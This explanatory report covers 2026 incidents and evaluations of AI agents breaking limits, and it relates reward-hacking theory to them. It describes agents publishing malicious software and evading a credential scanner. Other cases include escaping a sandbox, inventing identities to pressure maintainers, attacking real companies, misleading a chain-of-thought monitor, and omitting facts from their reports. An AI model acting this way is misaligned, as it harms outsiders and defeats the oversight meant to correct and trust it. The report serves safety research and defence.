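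In several experiments, Mythos 5 reached a different conclusion about whether the systems were real. In one, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the results of the agent's actions one at a time, without the rest of the run. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems, whereas the original agent had clearly concluded this in only about 1% of its actions.

This comparison probably overstates the agent's bias. The copies were answering a direct question, whereas the agent often didn't raise the matter. Unlike the copies, the agent had also read instructions saying that it had no internet access, so it had a better reason to expect a simulation.

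A second experiment avoids this problem because it compares the agent with itself. Anthropic paused the run at many points and asked whether the agent's actions might affect real systems. About 88% of the answers acknowledged that they might shortly after the agent settled on its plan, but roughly 15% did by about action 250. The agent's original instructions hadn't changed and it had seen more signs of a real internet in between, yet it became surer that nothing was real after committing to a plan that would be wrong if anything was.

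In a third experiment, Anthropic went back to the point where the agent was about to settle on its plan and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of continuations in which the agent wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only an outright statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from using its original route to upload the package. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of continuations.

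The last result counts against the idea that the agent was simply indifferent to real harm, but it seems to have needed near certainty that a target was real before it would stop. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, which is a high risk of attacking strangers to accept for a test. When Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2% and carried on.

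Reminders about limits also lost their effect quickly. When the last thing the agent had read was a reminder to leave alone any system not named in the task, it stopped 90% of the time. Three turns after the reminder, it stopped only 40% of the time. Anthropic suspects that the agent's own recent activity gave it a kind of momentum, and saw the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7.

Anthropic also used tools that translate the model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where the agent referred to a simulation, one tool produced text suggesting that the environment was real. Such tools can produce false output, and Anthropic calls this evidence inconclusive. It found no evidence that the agent knew its reasoning was misleading.

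Anthropic later ran the record through a monitoring system that reads agents' chains of thought. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions, because the agent's repeated claims that everything was simulated had misled the monitor too. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

All of these findings come from a company studying its own models, often with other AI models grading the answers. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks. METR will have access to staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents.

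### OpenAI's long-running model

At least one agent deliberately bypassed a security control. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before the company's first disclosure about Hugging Face, describes a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. In one task, the agent found that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions, and it tried to recover them from the servers that ran the evaluation. A security scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt. The agent then disguised the credential so that the scanner would miss it, and explained to the user in its comments what it was doing and why.

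OpenAI doesn't say whether the agent got the solutions or whether anyone outside the company owned the servers. The agent hid the credential from an automated check but was open with the user about its intentions, which is a little odd for an agent trying to escape detection. The July agents similarly directed their deception at the scorer.

The same model caused a milder incident on public GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI was testing it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better way to lower the learning rate, which controls how much the model being trained changes at each step. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but it followed the contest's instructions and submitted them on GitHub.

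The sandbox should have blocked this, but the agent spent an hour finding a flaw in it and then posted the result. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. One of those entries came from Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest.

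The main harm was that OpenAI lost control over the publication of its research. Other contestants benefited. The incident still matters for safety because the agent broke through a barrier to do something its operator had told it not to do.

OpenAI doesn't report what the agent was thinking. The agent had two conflicting instructions, and it may have treated the contest's rules as the more specific ones. It may also have forgotten the Slack instruction, since OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Neither explanation accounts for the hour it spent getting out of the sandbox, because that difficulty was a sign that it wasn't supposed to get out.

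OpenAI paused internal access to the model and restored it after adding more training and a monitor that reviews each whole run. When OpenAI replayed earlier situations with these safeguards, the monitor caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything the monitor missed to be low in severity. In one of the missed cases, the agent noticed that a resource had disappeared and explored the same user's other machines. It also tried and failed to get into other OpenAI employees' machines, which OpenAI saw no good reason for it to do.

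### The UK government's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. On 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. They later reviewed 122 runs on two simulated networks and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 runs.

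In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. A human reviewer rejected the code.

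The agent also sent messages to real people to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. Another agent posted public offers to collaborate with agents working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. As in the July intrusion, agents that were supposed to work separately had found one another.

This time, AISI had deliberately provided internet access so that agents could download tools, and it had switched off the developers' safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It had not told the agents to avoid attacking or deceiving people online, because it had not previously thought such instructions necessary. In some runs, an error in the prompt also made the task seem impossible to solve within its scope.

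That error can't be the whole explanation, because some agents went out of bounds even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. The PyPI case is similar, because Mythos 5 settled on its plan within its first 70 actions, before it had spent long on anything else. An agent may also go out of bounds just because it sees a promising route.

Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, both in one run. Nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) went out of bounds, compared with 1 of 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). The gap may partly reflect the reuse of accounts, since one agent's misconduct made it easier for later agents to join in.

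About 1 in 12 of AISI's runs went out of bounds, while Anthropic's July search found about 1 in 23,500. The two figures aren't comparable because AISI gave every agent internet access and a hard task, whereas Anthropic counted every run in which internet access might have been possible. Neither figure is an estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

AISI found no real-world harm from the attempts, although it says some actions had a limited effect. It also says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented the attempts from succeeding.

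AISI describes its evidence so far as mixed on whether the agents knew they were dealing with real people. Inventing identities to win over a maintainer doesn't settle the question, because an agent might do that whether it thought the maintainer was real or a character in a simulation.

Long runs add to the uncertainty because agents regularly summarise their earlier reasoning to save space. According to NeuralTrust, an AI security vendor, AISI's technical report warns that these summaries can turn a suspicion that somebody is real into a flat statement that the person is part of the simulation. Anthropic's record of Mythos 5 suggests that a summary can also have the opposite effect. The agent almost stopped acknowledging that it might affect real systems after the first summary, but acknowledged this in about 40% of its answers after the second.

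Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI and a second external testing organisation both disclosed such incidents on 4 August, and that some of the attempts to compromise outside systems succeeded.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In the security tests discussed so far, operators had asked the agents to break into something. The agent that entered an Australian government website on 18 June 2026 had instead been doing research. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, OpenAI had asked it to look into public spending on medicines as part of an internal test of its abilities.

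The website provides statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It blocked some of the agent's requests, but the agent got round the blocks. The agent opened public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government has publicly explained how the agent got in.

The harm appears to have been small. In a statement quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and that the information accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" and said the Medicare system itself had not been compromised. He also said the agent's visits to three other government websites appeared normal.

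OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach caused more anger. It discovered the breach on 11 August, during a review of its models' misconduct, but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, 84 days after the breach happened. It sent the notice to a public mailbox for reporting security flaws. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government had not noticed the breach, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would look into why.

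Albanese said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". That fairly describes what the agent did, but doesn't show whether it recognised the refusal as a rule and ignored it, or treated it as a technical fault to work around. One of the July agents mistook Hugging Face's lockout for an overloaded service. OpenAI has said only that its models took actions the company did not intend, and nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right without the agent's chain of thought.

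Anthropic says of its own incidents that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, because users don't normally tell Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The Medicare case shows that an agent can break into a real system without being asked to hack, though it doesn't refute Anthropic's claim, because the agent was a different company's model.

Another case involving OpenAI's agents is less well documented. Sputnik's *Australian Prime Minister Says OpenAI Hacked Medicare* (2026) relays a Reuters report that a group of the agents took over a German website in the spring and turned it into a message board for other agents. This would fit the note-leaving that OpenAI traced to May. However, Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and it gives no details of the agents' task or reasoning.

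### What each agent appears to have believed

The table groups the main cases by the best available evidence of what the agent believed. Mythos 5 has its own group because it said it was in a simulation, but Anthropic's experiments give reason to doubt how far that belief guided its actions.

| Agent and task | Out-of-bounds action | What people had set up wrongly or left open | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
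| **Believed the target was part of the exercise** | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version: find a flag | Took over an outside party's machine | Open internet; broken exit command | Stolen credentials; one person's data read |
| Anthropic research model: find a flag | Broke into a company's system | Open internet; target shut down after 24 hours | Files downloaded; remote-control program installed |
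| Claude Opus 4.7: find a flag | Attacked a company it knew was real | Open internet; fictional company shared a real name | User data taken; an account deleted |
| **Said it was in a simulation, but the belief is doubtful** | | | |
| Claude Mythos 5: find a flag | Published malicious software | Open internet | Ran on 15 systems; one company's database entered |
| **Knew it was getting round a barrier** | | | |
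| OpenAI long-running model: solve a problem | Tried to recover private solutions | Scanner that the agent could get past | None reported |
| **Reasoning unknown or unclear** | | | |
| OpenAI long-running model: train a small model quickly | Left its sandbox and posted to GitHub | Conflicting instructions; flaw in the sandbox | Internal research made public |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI: solve a simulated network | Targeted real people and a software project | Deliberate internet access; some faulty prompts | No real-world harm found |
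| OpenAI agent: research spending on medicines | Entered non-public parts of a Medicare website | Not disclosed | Internal files accessed; no sign of access to patient records |

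## How often agents break limits under test, and what lowers the rate

Incident reports cannot show how many agents met the same situation and stayed within their limits, so researchers estimate how often agents break limits by running a model many times on set tasks and counting the runs in which it breaks a rule. Published rates for 2026 models range from zero to almost two-thirds. AISI and OpenAI got opposite results on whether GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, keeps to its limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

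### Cheating on AISI's standard hacking tests

AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* on 21 July 2026. It defines "cheating" as trying to reach a task's goal by a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its explicit rules. Failed attempts count, and the agent need not have meant to deceive anyone.

The tasks were capture-the-flag exercises in simulated environments, and nobody prompted the models to cheat. Another language model read the record of each run and marked whether the agent had cheated at any point. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases people had found by hand. The monitor may still miss some cheating, so AISI treats the results as lower bounds.

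Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates for all five models. The counts below are calculated from the 475 runs per model reported in The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

| Model | Share of runs with attempted cheating | Approximate number of runs |
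|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 37 |

If the runs were independent, each percentage would have a margin of error of 2 to 3 points either way. The gap between Sol and Mythos Preview is therefore probably real, but the differences among the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. The margins would be wider if the 475 runs included many attempts at the same tasks.

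AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheats, and concluded that the details of training matter a good deal. OpenAI's models mostly cheated by attacking systems other than the target or searching the internet for solutions, while Claude models more often bypassed restrictions in the sandbox.

It is hard to say how many of these agents noticed the rule they were breaking. The Decoder reports that Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the violation in 40% of cases. Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the action in 87% of cases, because the amount it writes varies from step to step. An agent that didn't mention the rule may have missed it, or may only have left the thought unwritten. Some agents clearly did notice. Sol once considered whether using a particular tool would break the rules, then took a different action that they also prohibited.

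When AISI questioned the models afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Often they admitted the action but said the rules allowed it. AISI thinks some of these cases may have been genuine misunderstandings.

In the most extreme case, AISI had accidentally made the task impossible, and the agent ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's test infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against a less secure design.

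### A simulated supply-chain attack

In September, AISI tested for a rarer and more serious behaviour: whether an agent would carry out a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people use. The test drew on earlier incidents and ran entirely in a simulation, so no live systems were at risk. AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. The article doesn't give the number of runs, and in a small sample a few runs can change a percentage considerably.

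These figures count only completed attacks, not failed attempts, so part of the gap may reflect Astra's greater skill. Skill is probably not the whole explanation, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned activity more often in general, including creating fake identities to deceive developers and using fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of the test, since Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs that its surroundings weren't real. This could raise or lower the measured rate. A model that suspects a test may behave more cautiously, or it may attack more freely because it thinks nobody can get hurt, as Mythos 5 seems to have done in Anthropic's incident.

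### OpenAI's tests of the same two models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release, gives a much better picture of Astra. In one test, prompted by the July intrusion, OpenAI used some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second flag in the surrounding test equipment, which was outside the agent's scope. Reaching that flag took about as much effort as solving one of the easier ExploitGym tasks.

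At the highest reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted flags in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it captured the real flag by the permitted method in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives Sol's rate as 48%, perhaps because that figure includes runs at other effort levels.

Two further tests begin just after something has blocked an agent during office work. In one, the agent has received a warning such as "access denied". Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In the other, a second model has blocked the agent from running a risky command. Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying something similar, and Astra never did. OpenAI built both tests after Astra's training had ended, so Astra can't have trained on them.

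If no agent breaks a rule in *n* independent runs, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Three hundred clean runs would therefore be compatible with a rate of 1%, at which about 100 agents in a test of 10,000 would break the rule. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of failures in these tests does not establish that Astra is reliable elsewhere.

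### Why the percentages cannot be compared

| Test | Situation | What counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | Hacking tasks with a set scope | Any attempt to cheat | 12.6% | Not in the study |
| AISI, September | Simulated internet | A completed supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI, planted flags | Hardest ExploitGym tasks | A substantial attack on test equipment | 55.4% | 0% |
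| OpenAI, warnings | Office task already blocked | Looking for a way round the warning | 64% | 19% |

Sol's rate varies tenfold across the table. Tests that count attempts tend to give higher rates than tests that count only completed attacks, and an agent that has met a barrier has more reason to look for a way round it than one whose task is going well. The evaluators also gave agents different time limits, tools and rules. So Sol's 6.3% in one test doesn't mean it behaved better there than when it scored 12.6%.

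METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* had reported an even larger spread in 2025. OpenAI's o3 cheated in 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) at one collection of tasks and in 39 of 128 (30.4%) at another, where it could see all the code that calculated its score. An average of the two rates would depend mainly on how many tasks came from each collection.

Differences in counting do not fully explain why Astra did better than Sol in OpenAI's tests and worse in AISI's. The planted flags in OpenAI's tests were in test equipment, similar to the systems that agents attacked in July, while AISI looked at attacks on software projects and their maintainers. Astra may have learned to leave test equipment alone without learning a general rule about scope. AISI also tested a pre-release version of Astra, which may differ from the one OpenAI released. Running both tests on the same version would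 help separate these explanations.

*GPT-6 Astra*, a LessWrong commentary on the system card, rejects general conclusions about alignment drawn from counts on mundane tasks. This seems too harsh when two models take the same test under the same rules, because the comparison shows which did better on that test. The objection is stronger against OpenAI's broad claim that Astra is "better aligned" than Sol, since AISI's result favours Sol.

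### From tests to ordinary use

Evaluators often make misconduct more likely on purpose. AISI describes its test conditions as "deliberately permissive". OpenAI chose the ExploitGym tasks for their difficulty and ran them without the protections that customers get.

Some of the rates also apply only once a particular problem has arisen. Sol looked for a way round a warning in 64% of the runs in which it met one. If it met such a warning in 1 of every 100 ordinary tasks and behaved as it did in the test, it would look for a way round it in 0.64% of tasks. A proper estimate requires knowing how often real tasks run into barriers.

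The test closest to ordinary use is a simulation in which OpenAI gave Astra more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misconduct than Sol, and OpenAI calls the overall prevalence very low. However, OpenAI judged misconduct from the chain of thought, and it reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of the drop may therefore come from less revealing reasoning.

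Anthropic searched about 481 million records covering a much wider range of work. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic was looking for cases about as severe as its four known incidents, or worse. Most of the cheating that AISI counted would not have qualified, so the tiny number of incidents Anthropic found doesn't contradict AISI's much higher rates.

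The rate is also a poor guide to the harm each violation could do. AISI points out that the consequences could grow even if models cheat no more often than before. Models are getting better at breaking into networks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. An agent that breaks its limits once in 1,000 runs is a bigger concern if it can get into a network like that.

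### Telling agents to stay within limits

OpenAI reported the largest effect from instructions. Its research models had been running with short, generic instructions. The production version of Codex has a system prompt (standing instructions) that encourages the agent to stay within bounds, and its own harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. After the intrusion, OpenAI measured how often models compromised out-of-scope infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The production prompt and harness could reduce the rate to less than 1% of the baseline.

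That is 1% of the original rate, not 1% of runs. If the baseline was 55.4%, as in the test with planted flags, the new rate would be below 0.55%, or about 1 run in 180. A test with 10,000 agents could still include up to 55 that attacked something out of scope.

OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and doesn't give the baseline or the number of runs. It attributes the result to the Codex harness in one passage and to the ChatGPT harness in another. It also changed the prompt and the harness together, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the wording.

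Changing the wording of instructions helped less in METR's 2025 tests. Adding requests to o3's instructions, such as to use the intended method or not to cheat, made little difference to how often it cheated. The experiment was small and used an older model, but the requests were about as plain as a user could make them.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) found that the wording of an agent's instructions could greatly affect how often it cheats. Their benchmark, *ImpossibleBench*, adapts existing coding tasks in which a program must match a written description and pass a set of automatic checks. It changes the checks to contradict the description, so an agent can pass only by violating the description, for example by tampering with the checks. The agent's pass rate is therefore its cheating rate, and nobody has to interpret its reasoning or decide whether it meant to cheat.

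On one version of the benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks. On another, stricter instructions to stop if the checks were wrong, and not to work around them, cut its rate from more than 85% to about 1%. These are short coding problems inside the agent's own workspace, though, and an agent might reasonably take the checks as the better guide to what the user wants if nobody tells it otherwise.

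METR's result may differ from the other two because the instructions left different amounts to the model's judgement. A request not to cheat works only if the model recognises that it is about to cheat, and AISI found that models often describe a violation as allowed. Telling the model what to do when the checks are wrong leaves it less to interpret. Similarly, in Anthropic's replays, a note forbidding access to the real company's website stopped Opus 4.7 every time.

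The kind of violation may also matter. METR looked for models gaming a score, which can be hard to distinguish from finding a clever solution. OpenAI counted break-ins to other systems, which an instruction to stay within bounds covers more clearly. Newer models may also follow instructions better, especially if their training included prompts like those used in production. Researchers could test these explanations by giving old and new models each wording on the same tasks.

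Explicit limits do not always keep agents in scope. For the July tests in which agents targeted real people, AISI had listed the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope. But OpenAI notes that AISI had not told the agents how they could use the open internet, and AISI considers this a possible contributing cause. In the September simulation, AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Help Net Security reports that Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

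### Requiring approval

An instruction can also tell an agent when to stop and ask. OpenAI tested this with office tasks such as handling email, sales records and web purchases. It made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but every task could be completed safely. The confirmation policy lists when the agent must get the user's approval, such as before making certain purchases or sending certain messages.

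| Model | Runs with a harmful outcome, no policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy cut the rate by around 60% for the three GPT-5.6 models and by much less for Astra, whose rate was already low. For Sol, unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%, but leaks of private data fell only from 14.1% to 8.8%. A purchase is an obvious moment to ask for approval, but an agent may not realise that it is leaking data, in which case a rule to ask first won't help.

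An approval step also depends on somebody giving a proper answer. In AISI's simulation, Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Help Net Security reports that Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A refusal might have stopped it, so the 29.2% may be partly due to the automated reply.

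### A permitted way to stop

Zhong and colleagues also let models hand a task over to a person. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12% on contradictory tasks taken from real software projects.

The result for o3 suggests that an agent may respond better to another way of ending the task than to a prohibition, since METR had found that asking the same model not to cheat did little. However, the two groups used different tasks. Anthropic's replays of its research model also suggest this, at least when the offer to stop came early.

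Every task in *ImpossibleBench* is impossible, so stopping is always the right choice. The fall in cheating therefore can't show how often agents would give up on tasks that are merely hard. A developer who wants a persistent agent would need to mix impossible tasks with hard but solvable ones, and measure both how often agents cheat and how often they stop too soon.

An agent also has to report honestly that it is stuck. OpenAI gave models questions that normally require a web search, but without access to the search tool, and checked whether their final answers mentioned this. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as Astra. An agent that hides a missing tool is unlikely to make much use of an exit, but OpenAI did not test the two behaviours together.

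### Repairing broken tasks

If impossible tasks lead agents to break limits, repairing or removing those tasks should lower the rate, but the evidence for this is mostly circumstantial. Tasks that no OpenAI model had solved dominated the July message board, and AISI's most extreme case of cheating came from a misconfigured task. A better test would run the same agents on the same tasks before and after a repair, but neither OpenAI nor AISI appears to have published such a comparison.

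Fixing broken tasks would probably still leave a good deal of cheating. The five models AISI tested cheated in 8 to 14% of runs on a set of tasks designed to have an intended solution. Very hard tasks can also lead to cheating even when they are solvable, because after many failures an agent has little way of telling them from impossible ones. Astra solved a few of the ExploitGym tasks that OpenAI used for its test with planted flags, so at least some had a proper solution, yet Sol attacked the planted flags in more than half of its runs on that set.

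Fixing faulty tasks may matter more in training, where a model can earn a reward for getting round a fault, but OpenAI has published no figures on how much these fixes change a model's later behaviour.

### Penalties in training

OpenAI says it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions whenever it found them in Astra's training tasks, and that it did not build any of those tasks around planted flags. The fall from Sol's 55.4% to Astra's zero is therefore some evidence that the training also changed behaviour in a situation it did not cover.

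A test with a simulated message board gives similar evidence. OpenAI filled the board with instructions to misbehave, such as disclosing private information, and gave agents an unrelated browsing task. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them. OpenAI revised this test repeatedly to draw out bad behaviour, so Sol's figures can't be used to estimate how often it would behave this way elsewhere.

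Penalties were one of many changes between the two models. OpenAI also altered the data that Astra first learned from, taught it to work through examples of the company's rules of conduct, and changed its grading. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from the penalties. To find out, OpenAI would have to train two copies of a model in the same way, except that only one would be penalised for out-of-bounds actions.

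Penalties also apply only to the violations that a developer's graders detect. If the graders miss better-hidden violations, training may reward concealment as well as good conduct. OpenAI found that Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes in its chain of thought, and can sometimes avoid detection when told to try. OpenAI does not attribute either change to the penalties, and it found Astra less likely than Sol to break security restrictions overall. But AISI saw Astra complete more attacks than Sol after the same training, so Astra had at best learned from the penalties to respect some limits and not others.

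## How this differs from ordinary specification gaming

OpenAI classifies the July intrusion as reward hacking. Its technical report calls the attempt to steal solutions from Hugging Face "yet another unintended path to achieving high reward", in the same category as looking up answers on public websites. That category also includes a boat in a video game that went round in circles for points. The boat and the July agents have something in common, but researchers had described several distinct kinds of failure long before 2026, and the intrusion fits more than one of them. How a developer classifies the intrusion affects what it fixes, because its graders penalise only the kinds of misconduct they check for.

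### The established categories

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato et al., 2020) collects about 60 examples of agents meeting the letter of an objective but not its intent. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress towards the finish. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored on average 20% more than human players.

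*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) separates reward hacking from negative side effects, using the example of a robot that cleans an office. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it may close its eyes, which is reward hacking. If it knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room, the broken vase is a side effect. Both failures come from a badly chosen objective, but the robot that breaks the vase still does its job. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) also treats the two as separate problems, in a set of small simulated worlds for testing agents.

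Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Let *S*(π) be the score that a policy π can expect and *V*(π) its value by the designers' true wishes. The score is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

*S*(π′) > *S*(π) but *V*(π′) < *V*(π).

At least one change in behaviour would raise the score and make the result worse, but training won't necessarily find it.

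Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. A score that counts only the attic and bedroom is safe. To raise it, the robot has to clean at least one more of those two rooms, and the most it can leave undone in exchange is the kitchen. A score that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both other rooms.

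Whether the score can be hacked depends on what the robot can do. If its battery lasts for only one room, the attic-only score is safe, because the robot can never clean two rooms and no choice is better than cleaning the attic. A larger battery makes the same score hackable.

The score that counts two rooms also becomes unsafe if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time earns 0.5 points on average and cleaning the kitchen every time earns none, but the owner prefers the clean kitchen. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every such mixture is available, a score is safe only if it ranks all behaviour exactly as the designers would, or if either the score or the designers rank all behaviour equally.

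This definition no longer separates the closed eyes from the broken vase, because the score can rise while the true value falls both when an agent exploits a loophole and when the score omits a harm. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a narrower test, which applies only to scores that track the designers' wishes under some ordinary way of behaving, called the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the score satisfies those wishes less well than the base policy does. For driving, the base policy might be typical human driving. For an agent with an impossible task, a sensible base policy is to try the permitted method and then stop, and breaking into another company is clearly worse.

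Reward tampering means improperly influencing the process that produces the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) excludes merely gaming a reward function, so the boat's behaviour doesn't count as tampering. The paper distinguishes changing the reward function itself from changing the information it receives. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking, because a reward function could in principle prohibit it.

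The July agents tried both kinds of tampering, working on ways to interfere with the scorer and to falsify their records. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they examined showed a clear interest in altering the records. Everitt and colleagues call something an instrumental goal only if the agent can bring it about and doing so would actually increase its reward. Falsifying the records doesn't fit this definition, because OpenAI had never built the check that would have read them, so it could not have raised any agent's score.

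### Goals that training gets wrong

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a platform game, CoinRun, and rewarded it only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent avoided obstacles as skilfully as before but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

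Their definition requires that the agent earn a low reward in the new setting, and that its behaviour be more probable if it is pursuing some reward than if it is pursuing none. The second condition excludes agents that get stuck. The boat does not meet the first condition because it earned a high reward in the same game it had trained on.

Two of the experiments on this failure resemble parts of the July intrusion:

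- Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests.
- Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a partner that took the wrong order, the agent kept following it, although it could observe its own reward falling.

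Some July agents gathered credentials without a specific use for them, and many took direction from strangers on a message board. OpenAI traces the willingness to take direction from strangers to training with an official collaboration tool, which is similar to what happened with the expert partner.

The category doesn't fit perfectly, though. It requires correct feedback in training, but OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for going out of bounds. Shah and colleagues also require that the model be capable of the intended task. An agent given an impossible ExploitGym task couldn't do it, unless the intended task was to try honestly and then stop. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a faulty objective and bad generalisation can occur together, which probably best describes the July agents' training.

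### Five questions

Since the categories overlap, a single label can hide the features that matter most for prevention. Five questions bring them out.

1. Is the fault in the scoring rule or in costs that the score omits? This is the difference between the closed eyes and the broken vase.
2. Do the actions stay in the task environment or reach outsiders? The people who set a faulty task can correct it, whereas outsiders never agreed to take part.
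3. Did the agent break a stated limit or only an unstated intention? The definition of specification gaming refers to the literal specification, and it isn't obvious whether that includes an instruction that the scorer doesn't enforce.
4. Does the agent escalate when something blocks it? A fixed trick does much the same damage each time, but an agent that answers every barrier with stronger means can do more and more.
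5. Did the agent understand its situation? If it did, giving it better information is unlikely to help.

The table applies these questions to the boat, a coding agent that edits its own tests, the July intrusion, and the exercise in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because of a misconfigured test.

| | Boat race (2016) | Coding agent that edits its tests | Hugging Face intrusion | Opus 4.7 in a misconfigured test |
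|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Scoring rule | Scoring rule | Scoring rule and omitted costs | Omitted costs |
| Reach | Inside the game | Usually inside the user's project | Outsiders' systems | An outsider's system |
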